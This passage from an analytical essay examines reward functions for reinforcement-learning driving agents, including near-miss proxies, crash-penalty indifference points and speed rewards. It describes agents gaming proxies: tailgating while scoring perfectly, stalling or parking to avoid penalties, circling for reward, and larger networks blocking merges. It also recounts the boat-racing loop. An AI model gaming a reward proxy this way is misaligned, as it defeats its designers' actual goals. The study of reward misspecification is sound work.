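An agent can get very close to another car without ever crossing such a line. Take the car that is 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s. If it slows so that its closing speed in m/s is always a quarter of the gap in metres, the time to collision stays at exactly 4 seconds. The gap after t seconds is

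$$d(t) = 20\,e^{-t/4}$$

which falls to 2 m after 9.2 seconds. The car never has to slow at more than 1.25 m/s², so it adds nothing to a hard-braking count either. It ends up tailgating with a perfect record on both measures.

A penalty that grows gradually avoids a sudden jump at a threshold. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, replaced hard cut-offs in their safety score with a smooth decay. But smoothing a time-to-collision penalty does not stop a car from tailgating at the same speed as the car ahead, because its time to collision is infinite. Preventing that behaviour requires a measure that includes the distance between the cars.

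An agent that can plan its own route could lower its near-miss rate by avoiding traffic. This may reduce risk, but the near-miss rate can exaggerate the gain. In California, Li and colleagues report a hard-braking rate ten times lower on freeways than on arterial roads, but the crash rate is only 28% lower. In Virginia, the braking rate is also ten times lower on freeways, and the crash rate is about 74% lower. An agent rewarded for avoiding hard braking would therefore overvalue freeways in both states, and by far more in California. Disengagement counts have the same weakness, since a company can improve its figures by testing on quiet suburban streets.

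A car that drives at 30 km/h on a 60 km/h road rarely gains on the car in front, so its time to collision is usually infinite and it seldom needs to brake hard. The drivers behind have to brake or overtake, and only their cars might record the near misses this causes.

At least two teams have seen agents learn to drive this way. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early reward function that gave the agent credit for every second it kept a positive speed. The agent learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative. In *DriveMind* (2025), agents trained on a collision penalty alone ended up at near-zero speed, as the parked-car argument predicts. Another reward in the same comparison included a term for forward driving, but its large safety penalties outweighed that term and the agent was often overcautious.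 Lu and colleagues report that they could control the speed of their simulated traffic agents without the agents stalling to improve the score, but they still recommend checking that the motion is physically plausible when interpreting such scores.

Some designers give a small bonus for each time step without a collision, according to Delavari and colleagues. This directly rewards driving slowly. At ten steps a second, a 10 km trip takes 9,000 steps at 40 km/h and 18,000 at 20 km/h, so the slower car collects twice the bonus.

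Crash records give some reason to worry about the traffic behind an automated car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of crash reports from automated-vehicle testing in California between 2014 and early 2017. In most of the collisions, another vehicle rear-ended the automated car, which was usually stopped or nearly so. This doesn't establish that the automated cars behaved oddly, because human drivers also get rear-ended while waiting at lights. But a time to collision calculated only for the vehicle ahead would not have detected the danger in these crashes. A designer could also calculate it for following vehicles, and deduct reward when the automated car makes another driver brake hard.

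A reward function can penalize the same harm more than once. If it has separate penalties for a low time to collision, a short following distance and hard braking, a single cut-in by another driver can trigger all three. Knox and colleagues treat this kind of redundancy as a warning sign, partly because it makes the combined effect of the terms hard for the designer to understand.

Overlapping penalties can discourage the right response to an emergency. Suppose a reward function deducts 1 point for hard braking and 50 for a collision. An agent that brakes gently and accepts an extra 1% chance of a collision loses an average of 0.5 points, so it scores better than an agent that brakes hard and avoids that risk. Many reward functions already penalise hard braking for discomfort, and penalising it again for danger makes this problem worse.

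### A risk term that helped an agent learn

Near-miss terms can still be useful despite these objections. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), three of whom also wrote the 2024 review of reward functions, make the best case for them here in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They start with a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward slightly penalizes every step of waiting and treats only a collision as unsafe, a long enough wait brings a larger total penalty than ramming the obstacle. They argue that changing the weights can mitigate this but not fully solve it, because the reward still doesn't reflect the risk of the actions that lead up to a crash.

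Their reward adds a penalty that rises as the car gets too close to something. The penalty has a geometric part, based on fixed clearances, and a dynamic part, based on speeds. For a car following another in the same lane, the lengthwise part of the formula is

$$P = \left[\left(\frac{x}{r}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

where x is the gap between the bumpers and r is the clearance the designers want. The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and almost nothing beyond it.

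In the dynamic part, r comes from the RSS formula for following distance. With the paper's settings, two cars travelling at 6 m/s (the agent's top speed) should be 7.4 m apart. At a gap of 2 m the penalty is 0.98, so this term penalizes tailgating even though the time to collision is infinite. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty is based on time to collision, assuming that both vehicles accelerate towards each other as hard as they can. It starts at 7 seconds and grows as the time shortens.

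The design also avoids some double counting. Only the most dangerous nearby road user contributes to the penalty at any moment, and the comfort term omits following distance because the risk term already covers it.

They trained agents in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner, and tested them on three junctions that the agents had not seen. One agent's reward covered traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort. Another agent had the same reward plus the risk term:

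| Share of the permitted traffic | Collisions, without → with risk term | Left the road, without → with | Reached the goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 75% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper's headline figure of a 21% fall in collisions matches the average drop in percentage points. In relative terms, collisions fell by 38% to 45%. The agent's average speed rose slightly in the lightest traffic and fell by less than 5% in the heaviest, so it did not reduce collisions by driving very slowly.

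The agent did leave the road far more often. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. It also looks like a mild case of a proxy distorting behaviour, since the agent seems to swerve off the road to avoid other cars. Even so, the combined rate of collisions and road departures fell by 9 to 15 percentage points at every traffic level.

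The result is good evidence that a risk term can help a weak agent learn more from the same amount of training. It is much weaker evidence about how the term would affect an agent that drives well, because this agent still crashes on a fifth of its attempts in the lightest traffic and is far too unskilled to exploit fine details of the formula.

Danger signals can also help without being part of the reward. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) used them to choose which recorded situations an agent should practise on most. He trained seven agents on more than 100,000 real driving scenarios from Waymo and tested them in simulation. Some agents practised most on moments that hand-written rules marked as dangerous, such as sudden braking or another vehicle on a converging path. Others practised most on rare manoeuvres, or on moments where five simpler models disagreed about what to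 do.

All of these methods beat ordinary sampling. The best one used the models' disagreement and cut the collision rate from 16.0% to 5.5%. The agent is not rewarded for making a moment look less dangerous, so training does not encourage it to manipulate the signal.

### Near misses that do harm

Some near misses are bad in themselves, not only as signs that a crash might have happened. A driver who passes a cyclist at speed with 30 cm to spare may frighten her so badly that she gives up cycling on that road, even if the driver had perfect control and the risk of contact was tiny. Knox and colleagues give a related example in which a passenger feels in danger because the car brakes safely but later than a human would.

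Avoiding this kind of fear is an objective in its own right, so it belongs in the reward function and needs its own measurement. A car passing parallel to a cyclist is not on a collision course, so the time to collision is infinite however small the gap. Passing distance and speed would be better measures. The designer then has to weight fear and the chance of a crash separately, or the reward will count one of them twice.

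### Letting safe distances emerge

The simple reward that Farama Foundation recommends for its highway-env simulator leaves the agent to discover a safe following distance by itself. Written out, it is:

$$R = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b \times \text{collision}$$

Here v is the car's speed and a and b are weights.

This formula avoids the problems of thresholds and double counting, but the agent needs enough crashes to learn from. Designers can produce more crashes in a simulator by making the cars in front brake suddenly much more often than real ones do. The agent will then learn a following distance that suits the simulated traffic. It may keep too far back on a real road if sudden braking is a hundred times too common in the simulator, and it will tailgate if sudden braking is too rare. The traffic model, rather than the reward function, now contains the designer's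 judgement about safe distance, which may be harder to notice there.

One practical advantage of the simple reward is that a developer can still use time to collision to test how the finished agent drives. The agent has never earned or lost points for that measure, so it has had no direct incentive to manipulate it.

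## How much crash risk a reward function accepts

When a reward function rewards progress and penalises collisions, the size of the collision penalty determines how much risk the agent will take. A designer who sets the penalty at −10 has therefore chosen an acceptable crash rate, often without calculating it. That rate, called the indifference point, is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

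### Working out the indifference point

Suppose that arriving is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −C. A car that arrives on a fraction p of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of p − (1 − p)C. This equals the parked car's 0 when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = C$$

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. With C = 10, a car that completes ten trips per crash gets the same score as a parked car, and a car that completes eleven gets a higher score.

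If every trip is L kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the distance driven per crash at the indifference point is (C + ½)L. For 10 km trips and C = 10, that is one crash per 105 km. American drivers have roughly one reported crash per 800,000 km, based on the RAND figures. Matching that rate on 10 km trips would require a C of about 80,000.

The same C sets a different standard on trips of different lengths:

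| Trip length | Distance per crash, C = 10 | Distance per crash, C = 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 21 km | 160,000 km |
| 10 km | 105 km | 800,000 km |
| 100 km | 1,050 km | 8 million km |

A longer trip exposes the car to more crash risk for the same single point. If a car crashes once every 2 million km and the crash penalty C is 80,000, driving scores better than staying parked on ten separate 10 km trips, but worse on one 100 km trip. A designer who tunes C on short simulated routes and then sends the car on long ones unintentionally changes the safety standard.

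Rewarding distance avoids this. If the agent gets 1 point per kilometre and loses K points per crash, it breaks even at one crash every K kilometres, however long the trip is. With the penalty of 10 in the opening example, that is one crash every 10 km.

Many reward functions also charge for time, so a parked car scores below zero. The number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point is then

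$$\frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

where each G is the return of that trip. A larger charge for waiting makes parking less attractive and so lowers the standard of driving that beats it.

We can't use an indifference point to predict how often a trained car will crash. Every crash loses points, so an agent that can avoid one without giving up other rewards will do so even if C is small. The size of C matters when driving more safely means giving up some other reward. Suppose overtaking would save a minute, which is worth 0.01 in the reward function. A crash would lose the 1 point for arriving and add the penalty C, so the agent overtakes if the added risk of a crash is below 0.01/(1 + C). That is about 1 in 1,100 with C = 10, and 1 in 8 million with C = 80,000.

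### The survey by Knox and colleagues

Knox and colleagues used indifference points to test published research. Their survey covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. They also proposed eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward function:

1. Does it reward behaviour instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same?
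2. Does it rank two trips in an order that nearly everyone would reverse?
3. Does its indifference point accept more risk than people would?
4. Does the trained agent have a bad habit that earns it reward?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Does it count one outcome twice?
7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably?
8. Does the published description omit part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a trip?

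Failing any of the first five checks shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is a warning. Warnings were common. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error, and only one of the ten papers fully specified its problem.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with staying parked. They could do this for nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the task used with the tenth. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

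The reward function in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator is an extreme case. It gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, which a car could regain by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Another reward function deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but it also added the car's speed in km/h to its score ten times a second, so at 60 km/h the car gained 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. A third paper used a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by real-world standards.

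The two remaining reward functions ranked the trips correctly but accepted very high crash rates. One was the junction reward described earlier, which gives 1 point for crossing and −10 for a collision. The agent's return is 0.8 for crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for crashing, so attempting to cross has the same average return as waiting when there are about five successful crossings per crash. For a 20 m crossing, that is 0.11 km per crash.

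The strictest of the nine reward functions came from a project on driving through crowds. It subtracted about 2,300 points for a collision at the car's average speed. Arriving scored −31, waiting until time ran out scored −120 and crashing halfway scored about −2,342. With these scores, driving and waiting had the same expected reward at 25 successful drives per crash. The drives were only 40 m long, so this indifference point was 1.02 km per crash. (The survey's appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, but its final answer is consistent with −2,342.)

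Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers by multiplying the police-reported rate for Americans aged 16 to 17 by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would give a higher reward for driving than for parking to a car that crashed at almost 2,000 times that rate.

Distance per crash is a harsh measure for studies of junctions and crowds, where crashes are concentrated. A car that also drove between junctions would travel farther per crash. But one crash in every five crossings is still a terrible rate, and a fairer measure would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

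### The same test on newer reward functions

The papers in the survey date from before 2022, so its results are history. But some recent reward functions fail the same test.

For *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in the MetaDrive simulator. Their reward function gives 1 point per unit of distance along the lane, adds a small bonus for speed and deducts 40 points for a crash. The trained agent's total reward per drive approached 200 points. A drive that ended in a crash halfway would score roughly 100 − 40 = 60, compared with 0 for a car parked in the middle of its lane. Even if half of the 200 points came from a bonus for finishing, the drive that crashed would still score about 50 − 40 = 10. If the unit of distance is a metre, driving about 40 m earns enough points to offset a crash.

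NVIDIA's starter reward, from May 2026, deducts 10 points for a collision. If its progress term is the fraction of the route covered, the reward for completing ten routes offsets the penalty for one crash. For 10 km routes, that is one crash per 100 km. If progress is measured in metres, the reward for driving just 10 m offsets a crash.

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) uses a more elaborate reward. Every tenth of a second, the car earns a score for progress relative to the speed limit, and several factors for driving quality can reduce that score. If the car hits something during a 3.2-second stretch, the return for that stretch becomes −5 and the car earns nothing afterwards. If perfect driving at the speed limit earns 1 point per step, a car that drives perfectly for 3.2 seconds and crashes in the next stretch scores 32 − 5 = 27 without discounting, while a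 parked car scores 0.

Losing all later reward deters this agent from crashing much more than the −5 penalty does. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step, driving perfectly at the speed limit forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Driving forever at 90% of the limit without crashing is worth 90. Driving at the full limit is also worth 90 if the agent crashes in 2.8% of its 3.2-second stretches, which at 50 km/h is one crash about every 1.6 km. The agent would therefore accept a crash rate of up to that level to drive at the full limit instead of 90% of it. The crash rate it would actually accept is probably lower, because the reward function also penalises near misses and a car that crashed this often would have many of them.

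Selim and colleagues' planner nevertheless outscored earlier learned planners on the nuPlan driving benchmark and drove a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. Training had also penalised it for departing from recorded human driving. This penalty probably produced much of the caution that the reward function did not, so the results are reassuring only while the penalty remains strong.

Planners that score candidate paths have the same problem. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a tunable collision penalty with separate weights for progress and comfort. Changing any of these weights can change how much risk the planner will take, so it would be sensible to recalculate the indifference point after each change. This takes a few minutes and needs no simulator.

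### How often people and robotaxis crash

The best recent crash figures for both human drivers and robotaxis come from studies of Waymo. Its September 2026 update covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute, a research body funded by US insurers, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human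 drivers.

The table converts these rates into kilometres per crash. The first row uses the IIHS figures, and the others use the detailed rates Waymo has published for 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The last column gives the value of C that would make the indifference point equal the human crash rate on 10 km trips.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, km per crash | Waymo, km per crash | C for the human rate |
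|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 400,000 | 1.3 million | 40,000 |
| Any reported injury | 410,000 | 2.3 million | 41,000 |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 960,000 | 5.4 million | 96,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 7 million | about 120 million | 700,000 |

The first two rows come from different studies and are not directly comparable. The IIHS figure for human drivers is about twice RAND's national crash rate, probably partly because IIHS studied cities and counted each vehicle in a crash separately.

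Waymo's serious-injury rate is the least certain number in the table, because it is based on about three crashes. The company's benchmark for human drivers covers ordinary streets in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. It does not fully adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

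IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Crash rates for human drivers and robotaxis are hard to compare because about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, while robotaxi companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage. To account for this, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions one by one. They judged only 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes to be definitely or possibly worth reporting to the police. They say this method cannot keep up as fleets grow.

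The study also found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were, despite the worry that cautious automated cars are prone to such crashes. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The older Californian crash reports did not include this comparison with human drivers.

An indifference point marks the worst driving that is still better than no trip at all. These rates do not settle where it should be, because people tolerate drivers who are much worse than average. Knox and colleagues treat the law as a rough guide, since the United States lets 16-year-olds drive, but not drunk. Their figures imply that a drunk 16-year-old crashes about once every 2,000 km and a sober one about once every 75,000 km. On 10 km trips, a C between 200 and 7,500 would put the indifference point between those two rates. Even the bottom of that range is 20 times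 the C = 10 in the first example.

### Teaching a beginner with a large penalty

People usually defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a large one can keep an agent parked while it is still learning to drive. With a penalty of C = 80,000, even an agent that crashes on one trip in 10,000 has an expected return of about −7, so it does better by parking.

But Knox and colleagues point out that as the agent improves, the penalty has to grow to have the same effect. If a designer lowers the penalty by trial and error until the agent starts moving, the result suits an agent that still crashes constantly. That penalty will be too small once the agent has trained for longer and drives better.

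Raising the penalty during training, as they suggest, requires a schedule. One possibility is to keep C at half the number of trips that the agent currently completes per crash. The expected return is then

$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p}{2}$$

This is always above 0, so driving scores higher than parking at every stage. An agent that crashes on every second trip would train with a penalty of C = 0.5. The penalty would reach 80,000 only when the agent completed 160,000 trips per crash.

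This schedule solves the problem of the parked beginner, but the average return at the final stage is hard to measure. That average is 0.5, while a single crash scores −80,000. The standard deviation of the return is about 200 points, so measuring the average to within about 0.1 would take some 4 million trips, or 40 million km of simulated driving. Without that much data, a good policy could look terrible because of one unlucky crash, or a reckless one could look perfect because it happened not to crash. Practising dangerous situations more often would help, if the designer corrects for how rare they are on real roads.

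Knox and colleagues propose raising the penalty but leave learning from a stricter reward function to future research. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, which is now common. Selim and colleagues first trained their planner to imitate recorded driving and then improved it using the same recordings. Such an agent cannot miss out on practice by staying parked, because the recordings already contain plenty of driving. A very large penalty could still make its estimates of future reward unstable, but the risk of a beginner learning to stay parked gives little reason to set the penalty as low as 5.

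### Pricing outcomes in money

A single C also gives a scratched bumper the same penalty as a death. Waymo estimates that, excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph. A designer could set a separate penalty for each level of severity, but would then need a consistent way to choose those penalties.

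Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a trip in dollars, so that the reward is the trip's expected net benefit to everyone it affects. They knew of no driving research that had used such a reward, but public agencies already price many of the same outcomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists values for travel time and the risk of death.

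The price put on a death is called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The current American figure is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated in March 2026).

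Measuring crash losses in money accounts well for severity. The earlier choice was between scraping a barrier and running a 10% risk of killing a pedestrian. If the scrape costs $3,000 and the death $14.2 million, the expected losses are $3,000 and $1.42 million, so the agent scrapes the barrier.

Converting penalties to dollars also makes bad ones easier to spot. If a passenger values a 10 km trip at $15 more than staying at home, then C = 10 values a crash at $150. That is less than many people would pay for a new bumper, and few designers would choose it deliberately.

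If a death is priced at the value of a statistical life, the same trip breaks even at about 950,000 successful trips per death, or one death per 9.5 million km. The fatality rate in the RAND report works out to one death per 148 million km on American roads. So a reward function with realistic prices would rate driving above parking even at 15 times the current death rate, not counting injuries and damage. The agent would still give up as much as $1.42 in time, energy or comfort to remove a one-in-ten-million chance of a death.

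The weakest objection to pricing lives this way is that the figure is uncertain. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the US Department of Transportation set the value at $9.1 million but told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The highest of these figures is about two and a half times the lowest, whereas the indifference points of published reward functions are wrong by factors of thousands.

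People also disagree about whether every life should have the same dollar value. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi commented that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach (Federal Register, 2026). A car that used the doubled value would accept half as much risk to a child as to an adult for the same gain. Willingness to pay for safety also rises with income, so valuing each person's life separately would make the car more careful in rich neighbourhoods. A single national value avoids that result, but choosing one is a moral decision that can't be based on payment data alone.

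A more serious objection is that adding up dollars lets many small conveniences outweigh a death. If a fleet makes a million trips a day and faster driving is worth $1 to each passenger, the reward function would accept one additional death every two weeks. Any finite collision penalty makes a trade of this kind, and using dollars only makes it easier to see, but that doesn't show that the trade is fair. People who pay to reduce their own risk have some choice in the matter, whereas a pedestrian may bear the risk of a faster trip and gain nothing from it.

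Even with an agreed price on a life, the agent must still estimate the probability of a death, which is extremely small for any one manoeuvre. If it estimates one in a billion when the true probability is one in a hundred million, it will act as though a life were worth $1.42 million, a tenth of the agreed price.

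## Travel time and speed

Passengers want to arrive soon. A reward function can express this by rewarding speed, distance covered or the share of the route completed, or by penalising every second of the trip. The agent maximises the total reward over the whole trip, and these options give different totals even though they seem similar.

In the table, $v_t$ is the car's speed at step t, Δt is the duration of a step, $s_t$ is the car's position along the road, $L_0$ is the length of the planned route and $L_t$ is the distance left to drive.

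| What the reward counts | Reward at each step | Total over a trip | What it can wrongly favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | $v_t$ | distance driven, divided by Δt | detours and driving in circles |
| Distance covered | $s_t - s_{t-1}$ | net distance along the road | longer routes, and circling if backward steps cost nothing |
| Share of route | $(L_{t-1} - L_t)/L_0$ | share completed | dawdling, and stopping partway |
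| Time | $-c\,\Delta t$ | −c × trip time | ending the trip early, even by crashing |

### Paying for speed

Speed added up over time is distance, so without discounting, a reward proportional to speed depends only on how far the vehicle travels. At ten steps a second, a 10 km trip at 40 km/h takes 9,000 steps and earns 9,000 × 40 = 360,000 points. At 50 km/h, it takes 7,200 steps and earns 7,200 × 50 = 360,000 points. The agent therefore has no reason to hurry along a fixed route, but it does have a reason to choose a longer one, since a 12 km route earns 432,000 points.

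Designers can make the total reward depend on travel time by subtracting a constant from the speed. One reward function in the survey by Knox and colleagues gives a reward of (v − 40)/40 at each step, for speeds between 40 and 80 km/h. Ignoring the scale, the total is the distance in kilometres minus 40 times the trip time in hours. A 10 km trip scores 10 − 8 = 2 at 50 km/h and 10 − 5 = 5 at 80 km/h, so driving faster scores higher. But a 12 km detour at 80 km/h scores 12 − 6 = 6, which is more than the direct route scores at the same speed. The original study used a track of fixed length, so its agent could not take detours.

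Another reward in the survey equals the smaller of v and 10 − v, where v is speed in metres per second. It peaks at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and falls to zero at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its designers wrote it for a roundabout, where 18 km/h is sensible. An agent maximising the same reward on an open road would drive too slowly.

### Driving in circles

A reward for speed can favour circling the block over reaching the destination. The reward function mentioned earlier adds the car's speed in km/h to its score ten times a second. Its training task allows as much time as the route would take at 10 km/h, which is six minutes for a 1 km route. A car that drives straight there at 60 km/h arrives after one minute with 36,000 points, while a car that circles the block at 30 km/h until the time runs out collects 108,000. Penalties for cornering too fast and for steering against the route instruction would reduce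 the second total, but they would have to be large to close the gap.

The best-known case of this is an agent in a boat-racing video game, described in *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The agent learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that very little feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented this.

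Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving research they surveyed. They suspect that designers who tune rewards by trial and error notice an agent going in circles and fix the reward before publishing, though subtler loopholes would be easier to miss.

Deducting reward for backward steps stops a car from earning extra reward by circling, but not all published formulas do this. The MetaDrive reward of Li and colleagues multiplies the distance gained along the lane by a factor that is 1 when the car is driving in the correct direction and, as the formula is written, 0 when it is not. A car could therefore drive 100 m, turn round, drive back without losing reward, then turn round again and be rewarded for the same 100 m. An agent exploring at random is unlikely to discover this, because it takes two U-turns in traffic, but a planner that searches ahead might.

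### Paying for the share of the route

Measuring the route still to drive avoids circling altogether, because a lap that ends where it began leaves $L_t$ unchanged. The total can never exceed 1. (Knox and colleagues print the formula with $L_t$ and $L_{t-1}$ the other way round, which would make progress negative, but they clearly intend the version in the table.)

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) bases its entire training reward on route completion. At each step, the agent earns the percentage of the route it completes in that step, reduced by a factor for minor violations such as speeding. A collision ends the trip. The researchers limited the total reward to 100 points because some agents trained with an older reward for holding an ideal speed had learned to wait at green lights.

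A share-of-route reward does not depend on travel time, so the car earns the same 100 points whether it finishes in 12 minutes, 15 minutes or five hours. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the discount factor to encourage earlier arrival.

The discount factor does create urgency, but of a peculiar kind. Suppose a car makes steady progress over N steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Its discounted return is

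$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \frac{0.99^t}{N} \approx \frac{100}{N}$$

as a multiple of the full reward. At ten steps a second this is 0.0139 for a 12-minute trip and 0.0111 for a 15-minute trip, so the faster trip is worth 25% more. However, 63% of either total comes from the first ten seconds. The agent has a strong incentive to make progress right now and practically none to arrive early. Racing up to a red light raises the discounted return even though the car then waits there and arrives at the same time as before. And designers normally choose the discount factor to make learning stable, without asking how much passengers would give up to save a minute.

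In the CARLA simulator, the trained agent averaged 16.4 km/h, against 12.5 km/h for the best planner with hand-written rules, and it broke the benchmark's minimum-speed rule far less often. However, it completed only 82% of each route on average, while the rule-based planner completed every route. In a second simulator, nuPlan, every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had finished could get no more reward, so Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for each further moment without an infraction.

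Another weakness of rewarding every kilometre equally is that it treats getting halfway as half as good as arriving. The two ride services described earlier, one that always stops halfway and one that cancels half of its trips, therefore get the same score.

Knox and colleagues suspect that passengers usually benefit least from a drop-off point that is far from both the start and the destination. A designer could assign a value to each stopping place, for example 0 at the start, −0.5 at halfway and 1 at the destination, and reward the agent with the change in value at each step. The service that stops halfway would then average −0.5 and the one that cancels would average 0.5. However, the agent would lose points throughout the first half of every trip. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later gain would be discounted too heavily to make up for this loss, and the agent would do better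 by staying parked.

The right values also depend on the purpose of the trip. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger going to a drug store, who may need urgent medication or may want a snack. The car can't distinguish these cases. They suggest letting passengers indicate when arriving is very important.

### Charging for time

A penalty for each second of travel measures what passengers care about more directly than the other three. It applies to detours, circling and needlessly slow driving. But anything that ends the trip, including a crash, also ends the penalty, so a long enough wait can add up to a larger penalty than a crash, as in the earlier example of the blocked car.

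In the junction reward discussed earlier, the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting. The crowd-driving reward subtracts 1 point per second, and its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), with v in metres per second. A collision at almost zero speed therefore loses about 500 points, the same as waiting for a little over eight minutes. Both studies ended each run after two minutes at most, so the penalty for waiting never exceeded the penalty for a collision.

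A designer can remove the incentive to crash by continuing to count travel time after a crash, since the passenger still has to reach the destination. The count should also start when the passenger requests a ride. If it starts when the car moves off, the car can improve its score by waiting at the kerb until the traffic clears.

The travel-time penalty covers only the time of the person in the car. A car that pushes into the front of a queue saves its passenger 20 seconds and may delay 30 people behind it by two seconds each.

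### When average speed rises and journeys get longer

A developer who controls many cars could reward them for the flow of traffic as a whole, which would count everyone's time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens when such a reward measures the wrong thing.

*Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) introduced tasks in which automated cars share the road with human drivers. The tasks run in Flow, a research tool built on the traffic simulator SUMO. In the merging task, cars on a slip road join traffic on a main road. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The reinforcement learning agent controls only the acceleration of the automated cars. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that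 car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

The true reward, which Pan and colleagues used only for evaluation, favoured short average commutes and little acceleration. The training reward replaced commute time with the average velocity of all the cars. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), gives the weights for this task as 1 for commute time or velocity, 1 for acceleration and 0.1 for the gap between cars.

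Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of many sizes. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable values) as the smallest. One of the small networks in the merging task, which they used as a trusted reference, had a single hidden layer of four units.

The smaller networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed traffic on the main road slightly. The larger networks kept the automated cars stopped on the slip road. Traffic on the main road no longer had to make room for them, so average velocity rose, but average commute time got much worse because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

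Average velocity can rise even as average travel time gets worse. Suppose ten cars are on a 1 km stretch of main road and an eleventh is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds each. If it stays put, the other ten travel at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds each, and the average velocity rises from 20 to 250/11 = 22.7 m/s. But if the eleventh car is stuck for ten minutes, the average travel time also rises, from 50 to (10 × 40 + 600)/11 = 91 seconds. The stopped car counts as zero in the average velocity however long it waits, while its travel time keeps growing.

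The change came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a threshold of capability beyond which the agent behaves in a qualitatively different way and the true reward drops sharply. The reward function would have seemed to work to a developer who tested only small networks. In a separate traffic test, the researchers kept the network size fixed and gave the agent finer control over acceleration. The training reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell.

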